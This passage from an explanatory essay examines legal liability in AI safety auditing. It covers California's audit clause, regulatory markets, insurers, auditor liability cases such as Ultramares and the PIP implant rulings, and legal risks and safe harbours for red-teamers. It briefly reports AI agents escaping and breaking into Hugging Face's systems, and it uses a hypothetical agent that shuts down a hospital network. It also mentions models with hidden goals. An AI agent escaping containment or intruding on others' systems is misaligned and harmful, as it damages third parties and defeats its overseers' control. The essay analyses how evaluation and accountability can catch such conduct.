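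Mondaq calls the meaning of this clause unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. But the wording doesn't favour either side, so a developer could offer the audit as evidence of care, and a claimant could use the same report to show that the developer ignored its findings. Under the law, missing a standard doesn't create liability on its own, but claimants can still cite the failure alongside other evidence. In 2025 the Consumer Attorneys of California argued that courts could already consider whether a company followed good standards, and if that is right, the clause changes little.

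The clause can't have much effect yet because the state hasn't identified the standards. According to Mondaq, Governor Newsom's executive order of September 2026 brought forward the deadline for publishing criteria for verification organisations from January 2028 to 1 May 2027.

### Regulatory markets and Fathom's plan

The early California bill resembled a broader idea, in which private firms compete to regulate AI companies under government supervision. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposed such markets and worked through an example about attacks on the AI in commercial drones. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark later co-founded Anthropic, which would be a customer in such a market.

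The proposal responds to two problems that *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) describes. Legislators can't turn general legal duties into technical requirements quickly enough, which the paper calls a technical deficit. But if industry writes the requirements, private companies make choices about values that elected governments should make, which it calls a democratic deficit. Under the proposal, the government sets the outcome and licenses private regulators, and AI companies must buy regulation from one of them. In the pathogen example, the government might limit how often a novice gets useful help, and the regulators would compete to find better ways of testing and enforcing that limit.

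Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored SB 813, has promoted a weaker version. As Scholl describes it, the government would license the verification bodies, and developers could opt in to gain partial protection from liability. The bodies could impose no penalty except withdrawing a certificate, and doing so would lose them a client. Fathom also had an interest in the result, since by its own account to the California Senate it was one of the few organisations likely to qualify as a certifier under the 2025 bill.

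### Scholl's objection to competing auditors

Scholl argues that competition would push these bodies to be fast and lenient. A body that asked for more than the government's minimum would be slower and more expensive than its rivals, so developers would leave it, much as banks left strict credit rating agencies before 2008. California's Senate staff had raised the same worry about certifiers in 2025.

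Customers may not correct this. Scholl points out that people buying a building usually want strict fire rules, because they lose the building if it burns. But some buyers of AI might prefer a lightly checked product with more features, since much of the harm from a bad model would fall on other people.

Supporters of regulatory markets reply that the government would supervise the competitors. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What are regulatory markets?* (2020) quotes Hadfield and Clark's call for a public procedure for "regulating the regulator" and close attention to how the market works. This safeguard depends on the quality of the supervision, and a government that waited for a disaster before revoking a licence would repeat the mistake made with the rating agencies. The inspections and standard contracts that Brundage and colleagues propose would help, and so would paying for accuracy,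 as was done in Gujarat.

Under California's 2025 defence, a certificate from the most lenient certifier would have protected a developer in court as well as one from the strictest, so developers would have had good reason to buy the cheapest. Under the enacted law, a claimant can challenge a weak audit, which makes a rigorous one more valuable. The difference is smaller in practice because most lawsuits settle before a judge or jury examines the audit closely. Even so, Scholl's objection is much stronger against automatic protection than against a rule that lets courts judge the quality of the audit.

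### Whether insurers require audits

A liability insurer pays when its client causes harm, so it has a better reason than most of an auditor's customers to want a strict audit. It can refuse cover without an audit, charge less after a good one or exclude a risk until the client fixes a flaw. Hartford Steam Boiler, for example, an American insurer founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured because explosions cost it money.

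A policy limit weakens an insurer's incentive to ask for audits of the largest risks. Suppose an insurer covers only the first $500 million of a $10 billion loss. A $5 million audit would have to cut the probability of that loss by a full percentage point to save the insurer as much as the audit costs. If a court counts the whole loss, a cut of 0.05 percentage points is enough to match the audit's cost. Insurers may therefore ask for audits of frequent, moderately expensive failures and focus less on catastrophes.

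A few insurers already require checks of AI products. The AI Underwriting Company, whose staff include two of Brundage's co-authors, links insurance for AI agents to independent audits against its own standard, AIUC-1. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, examines AI models before it insures their performance. These policies mostly cover particular products and the businesses that sell or use them. There is no public evidence that an insurer has required a frontier developer to undergo a company-wide safety audit.

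Some insurers have instead tried to avoid AI risks. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. An insurer that excludes a risk has no reason to audit it. Brundage and colleagues want governments that buy AI to require frontier companies to carry explicit cover for AI risks, which would give insurers a reason to examine those companies.

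Investors may ask for audits before insurers do. Mondaq advises investors to find out whether a company has had an audit, what the auditor found and which problems remain. A frontier developer that plans to sell shares to the public, as Anthropic does, may face those questions.

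## What the auditor can be held liable for

An auditor's report can be evidence in a lawsuit against the developer, but the injured parties may also sue the auditor. In a variant of the hospital example, an evaluator tests a new AI agent and reports a low risk that it will damage other people's computers. The developer releases the agent, and a month later, while working for a customer, it shuts down the hospital's network and harms the patient. The evaluator had unknowingly run every test with the agent's internet access switched off.

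The developer, an investor in the developer and the patient might each sue the evaluator. There seems to be no reported decision on such a claim against an AI evaluator, so the likely answers come from cases about accountants, product seals and safety inspectors.

### The developer's claim

The developer's claim rests on its contract with the evaluator. A professional who agrees to do a job normally owes the client reasonable care, even if the contract doesn't mention it. A competent evaluator would have noticed that the internet was off, so the developer starts with a good case. It could claim the compensation it had to pay and perhaps its lost sales.

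An evaluator that works without a fee, as METR does, could still face a contract claim. American contract law requires each side to give something, and it would probably be enough that the developer provides access and the evaluator does the work and promises secrecy.

The evaluator's best defence is often the developer's own conduct. If the developer's engineers built the test environment and knew that internet access was off, many states would reduce the damages by the developer's share of the blame. The evaluator's defence would be even stronger if the developer had given a false answer on an assurance checklist like METR's. The contract may also cap what the evaluator owes.

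### The investor's claim

The investor has no contract with the evaluator. The leading American case on an auditor's liability to people outside the contract is *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (Cardozo, 1931), from New York's highest court. The accounting firm Touche, Niven & Co. had certified the balance sheet of a rubber importer, Fred Stern & Co., and supplied 32 copies, knowing that Stern would show them to lenders. The balance sheet put Stern's net worth at just over $1 million, but the company was insolvent. An employee had added more than $700,000 of invented sales to the ledger, and a jury could find that the auditors never checked the entry against the supporting records. Ultramares, a finance company, lent Stern money relying on the certificate and lost it when Stern went bankrupt. A jury awarded Ultramares about $188,000 for negligence.

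Cardozo agreed that the audit could be called negligent but threw out the award. If accountants owed a duty of care to everyone who might rely on their work, he wrote, a slip could expose them to "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". He contrasted this with an earlier case in which a seller of beans had asked public weighers to give the buyer a certificate of weight. The weighers owed the buyer care because informing him was the whole purpose of the job. Touche's certificate was mainly for Stern's use, and nobody had mentioned Ultramares.

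The court did order a new trial on the fraud claim, because fraud includes claiming knowledge one doesn't have. Touche had certified as a fact that the balance sheet matched the books. Touche said it had checked a sample of about 200 invoices, but it didn't claim that the sample included any of the 17 behind the invented sales. Cardozo held that sampling might be enough for ordinary entries, but not for an entry that should have aroused suspicion. An AI evaluator who writes "we tested the version customers use" without checking takes the same risk. The duty to avoid fraud extends to investors who were expected to see the report.

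Many states have since extended auditors' liability a little beyond *Ultramares* by following section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law. Under section 552, a careless supplier of business information is liable to a limited group of people whom it means to guide, or knows its client means to guide. Those people must have relied on the information in the kind of transaction it was meant to influence. California adopted this rule for auditors in 1992. New York still requires the auditor to have done something that links it to the particular investor. The table shows how the investor in the example would probably fare.

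| How the investor got the report | New York | States that follow section 552 |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator sent it to this investor to support a planned purchase of shares | Can probably sue | Can probably sue |
| The evaluator knew the developer would show it to a few possible buyers but had no contact with them | Probably can't sue | Can probably sue |
| The investor read it on the evaluator's website | Can't sue | Probably can't sue |

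METR's published reports mostly fit the last row. METR may have a second defence, because section 552 doesn't cover information given purely as a favour. But the section can cover information given for free in the course of a business or profession, and a court might well decide that evaluating models is METR's profession.

Audit mandates could widen an auditor's liability. Under a broader rule in Section 552, anyone with a public duty to supply information can be liable to the whole class of people the duty is meant to protect. An investor might argue that an auditor under the Illinois act has such a duty. The auditor could answer that the act requires the developer to get the audit, and that its purpose is to prevent catastrophes rather than to protect investors.

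A stock market listing creates another exception. Under the Securities Act of 1933, experts who consent to be named as having prepared or certified part of a company's registration statement can be liable to buyers of its shares if that part is materially misleading. They can defend themselves by proving they investigated reasonably. If Anthropic wanted to present METR as an expert in its registration statement, METR would need legal advice before agreeing.

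### The patient's claim

*Ultramares* concerned lost money, and courts have generally been readier to protect people from physical injury. Section 324A of the same Restatement applies when someone undertakes a service that they should recognise as necessary to protect others. If they do the work carelessly, they can be liable to a person who is physically hurt. The patient need not have read the report, and it makes no difference whether the evaluator charged a fee. But she must also prove one of three further points:

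- **The evaluator increased the risk.** Failing to discover a danger that already existed is usually not enough. She would do better if the report had led the developer to remove a safeguard.
- **The evaluator took over a duty the developer owed her.** This is more likely if the evaluator replaced the developer's own tests than if it gave a second opinion.
- **Someone relied on the evaluator's work, and this led to the harm.** An email showing that the developer cancelled its own network test because of the evaluation would be strong evidence.

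Courts have applied this reasoning to inspectors. In *Nelson v. Union Wire Rope* (1964), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld a verdict for workers hurt when a hoist fell at a building site. The defendant was an insurer that had inspected the site free of charge. In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher* (1967), a federal court in Delaware allowed a claim to proceed against Underwriters Laboratories, which had approved the design of a fire extinguisher that exploded.

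METR's liability would depend largely on what it had agreed to do. Reviewing a company's written argument involves much less than taking over its safety testing. Outsiders are more exposed to liability if they supply a test that the developer needs but can't run itself. METR could reduce its risk by stating in its contracts that the developer remains responsible for testing and must not drop its own checks because METR is involved. Such a clause would help less if METR knew that the developer was ignoring it.

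Giving a product a seal of approval can also create liability to its buyers. In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp* (Ault, 1969), a Californian bought shoes that carried the seal of *Good Housekeeping* magazine, slipped on her kitchen floor the same day and was severely injured. She alleged that the magazine had not tested the shoes, or had tested them carelessly. The appeal court let her sue the publisher for negligent misrepresentation, reasoning that because it had endorsed the shoes for its own profit, it owed a duty of care to buyers who relied on the seal.

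The publisher argued that calling the shoes "good ones" was only an opinion. Ault replied that the publisher had presented itself as a disinterested examiner with special knowledge, so even an opinion could make it liable. The seal's promise of a refund did not limit a claim for personal injury. But the court rejected liability without fault, because the magazine had at most implied that it tested samples, not every pair. The ruling allowed the claim to go ahead without deciding whether the shoes were dangerous.

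The hospital patient didn't choose the agent, so she didn't rely on the report the way the shoe buyer relied on the seal. She could invoke section 311 of the Restatement, which the court quoted. It covers physical harm to third parties when the speaker should expect that someone else's reliance on the statement would endanger them. She might qualify if the customer bought the agent because of the evaluator's report.

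*Hanberry* has had limited influence. In *Walters v. Seventeen Magazine* (1987), the California Court of Appeal called it the only reported California decision to hold a publisher liable for a product advertised in its magazine, and found for the publisher. The case fits METR poorly because METR has no seal and earns nothing from sales of the models it tests. A firm that sells certificates for display to customers would be a much closer match.

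### The breast implant cases in Europe

European courts have considered a certifier's liability to injured people in far more detail. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, was the notified body that certified PIP's quality system. It made eight visits to the factory between 1998 and 2008, announced every one in advance and never inspected PIP's business records. French officials discovered the fraud in 2010.

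Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV for €40,000. German courts rejected her claim, and Germany's highest civil court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union for guidance on EU law. In its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), the Court held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. But the body had to be alert, and if evidence suggested that a device might not comply with the rules, the body had to take all the steps necessary to do its job.

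The Court of Justice of the European Union also held that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but that whether patients have a right to compensation depends on national law. The German court then dismissed Schmitt's claim because nobody had established that TÜV ignored warning signs.

#### The French rulings

French courts took longer and disagreed. A court in Toulon found TÜV liable in 2013. Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015) reports that an appeal court reversed this ruling, leaving hundreds of women to repay their damages. According to the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021), France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, overturned the appeal decision in 2018 and sent the case to Paris. The Paris court then found TÜV liable for part of the period.

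Meanwhile, a second group of claims had reached the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence, which accepted claims from 13,456 women and rejected 6,205 because their papers didn't show that they had the certified model (*Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021). DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports an award of €3,000 each, or about €40 million in total. TÜV's lawyer told Le Quotidien du Médecin that a Versailles court had ruled the other way a month earlier.

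In May 2023 the Cour de cassation (2023) upheld TÜV's liability in the Paris case. From 2002 PIP had bought too little authorised gel to make its implants, and in 2004 it bought none. The auditors had seen purchase orders for the gel and had found repeated problems with sterilisation and complaint handling. Together these signs obliged TÜV to make a surprise visit, which would have exposed the fraud. TÜV couldn't excuse itself by pointing out that it had only taken samples or that PIP had corrected each problem.

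The Cour de cassation also upheld the liability of TÜV's French sister company, which had supplied the auditors. The auditors had played down the problems they found and recommended keeping the certificate, while their company grew closer to PIP and set TÜV's fee. Patients outside the EU could also claim, because they had trusted the European safety mark. The lower court had held TÜV liable only from September 2006. Because the gel records contained earlier warning signs, the Cour de cassation sent one distributor's claim to Lyon for reconsideration.

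Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025) write in *Product Liability and Safety 2025* that two more rulings in 2024 confirmed that the certifier could be liable for failing to carry out such inspections. In January 2024, a court awarded more than €10 million to 605 of 1,319 claimants, most of them British, according to Implant Register's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros* (2024).

#### What the rulings would mean for METR

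METR is not a notified body, and no EU directive gives it a duty to protect patients. But the French court also relied on a broader rule of French law, under which an outsider can sue over a breach of someone else's contract if the breach harmed them. This is close to the opposite of the rule in *Ultramares*. EU courts normally apply the law of the country where the damage occurs, so if the agent had shut down a hospital in Lyon, an evaluator in California could have faced a claim under French law.

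An auditor that sees that an AI developer used far more computing power than its declared training runs needed is in much the same position as an auditor that saw too few orders for gel. It may have had no duty to compare the figures at the outset, but once it has noticed the gap, it would be unwise to sign without an explanation. TÜV's partner was liable for its own auditors' work even though TÜV issued the certificate, which is relevant to a specialist that joins a consortium.

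### Would liability improve audits?

The case for liability is that a bad audit otherwise has few consequences for the auditor. A patient can't choose the evaluator, and a developer in a hurry may be happy with a careless one. TÜV could also have easily avoided its mistakes by comparing gel purchases with the number of implants. Certifiers who know they will owe damages for ignoring such evidence have a reason to train their staff to look for it and to refuse clients who won't explain it.

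The main argument against liability is that damages can far exceed an evaluator's resources. If an evaluator completes 20 assessments a year and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a $500 million judgment, the expected cost is $10 million a year. A commercial firm could add $500,000 to each fee, but METR charges no fees and would have to ask its donors for the money. One judgment would still bankrupt METR. The work might then pass to large accounting firms, which can absorb losses but may have more conflicts of interest.

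Fear of lawsuits also affects what evaluators write. An evaluator could replace "the risk is low" with a statement that it carried out the agreed procedures and doesn't guarantee any outcome. Such a report would be hard to sue over, but readers would learn little from it. An evaluator might also exaggerate the danger, because false reassurance leads to more legal claims than a false alarm.

Both arguments have merit, but they apply to different parts of an audit. Liability for ordinary carelessness makes sense when an auditor confirms something it could have checked, such as whether internet access was on or which model it tested. It makes less sense for judgements about whether a model has hidden goals, because competent people disagree and there is no settled method. Liability for dishonesty and recklessness is probably enough for those judgements if the auditor publishes its reasoning.

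Specific duties can also partly substitute for lawsuits. After the PIP scandal, new EU rules required notified bodies to audit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years. Certifiers could follow that rule without guessing what a court might later call alert.

### Caps, indemnities, insurance and statutory limits

An evaluator's contract can cap its liability to the developer. The cap is often the fee or a small multiple of it, although an unpaid evaluator would have to choose some other sum. Courts generally won't let a cap cover fraud, and many won't let it cover gross negligence. The cap doesn't bind the patient, because she never agreed to it.

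Under an indemnity, the developer promises to reimburse the evaluator for the legal costs and damages from the patient's claim. This is reasonable if the claim arises from something the developer concealed. If the promise also covers the evaluator's own mistakes, the evaluator has much less reason to be careful. The evaluator also depends on the developer's ability to pay, and a disaster large enough to trigger the promise might bankrupt the developer. The American securities regulator has long held that an accountant isn't independent if the client protects it from liability for its own negligence.

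Insurance avoids that dependence but may leave gaps. Professional liability policies often exclude bodily injury, while general liability policies often exclude mistakes in professional services. An evaluator with both could still be uninsured for the patient's claim, so it should ask the insurer about that exact case. EU law required notified bodies to carry liability insurance, but the Court of Justice held that this requirement alone didn't give patients a right to sue those bodies.

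Legislatures can limit an auditor's liability in ways that private contracts can't. In Germany, the auditor of a listed company's accounts owes the company at most €16 million per audit for simple negligence, with no cap for gross negligence or intent. Several American states passed laws protecting insurers from claims over their safety inspections after decisions such as *Nelson*. A cap like Germany's for AI auditors would make insurance easier to price, but if it also applied to claims by injured patients, some might go uncompensated when the developer couldn't pay.

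California has so far given auditors duties without such protection. Under AB 1405, the state can investigate an auditor, remove it from the register and refer it to the attorney general, according to a summary on Mondaq, which lists no immunity or cap on damages. An auditor can't review its own earlier work, or assign anyone to an audit who was materially responsible for its subject at the audited company in the past 12 months. A patient's lawyers could cite a breach of these rules as evidence that the auditor was careless.

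Brundage and colleagues want their proposed safe harbours to avoid a "liability gap", in which protecting the auditor leaves nobody liable for the harm. The safe harbours would cover only auditors who follow established practice. That condition is sensible for checks of records and security, but it offers little certainty where the field has not yet agreed on good practice.

### The legal risks of testing and publishing

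An evaluator can also get into legal trouble without making a mistake. The main American computer-misuse law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, bans access to a computer without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed the related ban on exceeding authorised access. It held that a police officer who looked up a licence plate for money hadn't broken the act, because he was allowed to use the database. The ruling helps researchers who have ordinary access to a model and use it in ways the developer dislikes, but it is much less help to someone who breaks through a technical barrier to reach hidden files.

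Since 2022 the US Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop companies from suing. It also may not cover studies of whether a model is biased or gives dangerous advice, since those aren't always about security.

Testing agents adds another risk, because a developer can authorise attacks only on its own systems. If an agent escapes and breaks into another company's systems, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, it does so without that company's authorisation. An evaluator who never intended the break-in would have a good defence to a criminal charge, but could still face a negligence claim for failing to contain the agent.

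Terms of service are a more common obstacle. They often forbid users to bypass safeguards, which is what a red-teamer does. The developer can close the researcher's account or sue for breach of contract. The artist Reid Southen lost access to the image generator Midjourney after he showed that it could produce close copies of film scenes.

A company may also sue over the published findings. In 2023 X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had criticised hate speech on the platform. X relied partly on its terms of service and on computer-misuse law. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2024 and said it was about punishing the nonprofit for its speech. A small evaluator might lack the money to defend such a case, even if it expected to win. It could also face a defamation claim if it published something false and damaging.

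Evaluators working inside a company have authorisation, but they also know more of its secrets. If METR published Anthropic's confidential training methods, Anthropic could sue for breach of contract and misuse of trade secrets, and perhaps ask a court to block publication. Federal trade secret law protects individuals who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It doesn't protect publication on a website, or disclosures about a dangerous model when no violation of law is suspected.

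### The safe harbour for good-faith research

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that developers make two voluntary promises to outside researchers. Under a legal safe harbour, the company promises not to sue over good-faith research that follows accepted rules for reporting flaws and protecting users. A technical safe harbour protects researchers from losing their accounts for the same work. More than 300 people signed an open letter in support.

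A promise not to suspend researchers' accounts is harder to keep than a promise not to sue, because a researcher's attempts to get bomb-making instructions look just like a criminal's. The paper suggests that companies let trusted outside bodies, such as universities, vet researchers in advance, or give suspended researchers a fair appeal. Either would make it harder for a company to admit only friendly researchers. The paper notes that some companies had already promised not to sue people who reported ordinary security flaws, but those promises often left out research into harmful model behaviour.

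Suppose that before the hospital accident, an independent researcher with no contract had found that the agent could break into outside networks. A legal safe harbour would stop the developer from suing her for testing its model. A technical safe harbour would let her keep her account and check whether the repair worked. Neither would protect her if she had tested the agent on the hospital's real network without permission, because the developer can't waive the hospital's rights. The safe harbours also wouldn't affect the patient's claim against the evaluator whose report was wrong.

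Protections for AI research have been only partly adopted. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI research from the ban on bypassing digital locks, and concluded that researchers' difficulties came mainly from platforms' control over access. The EU's Code of Practice went further in 2025 by banning retaliation. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that companies can choose to adopt.

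METR needs such promises less than most researchers when it works under contract, because the contract authorises its tests. It needs them more when it runs evaluations without the developer's involvement. Independent researchers without a contract depend on them most, and in the United States they still have to read each developer's policy to find out whether they could lose their account or be sued over a test.
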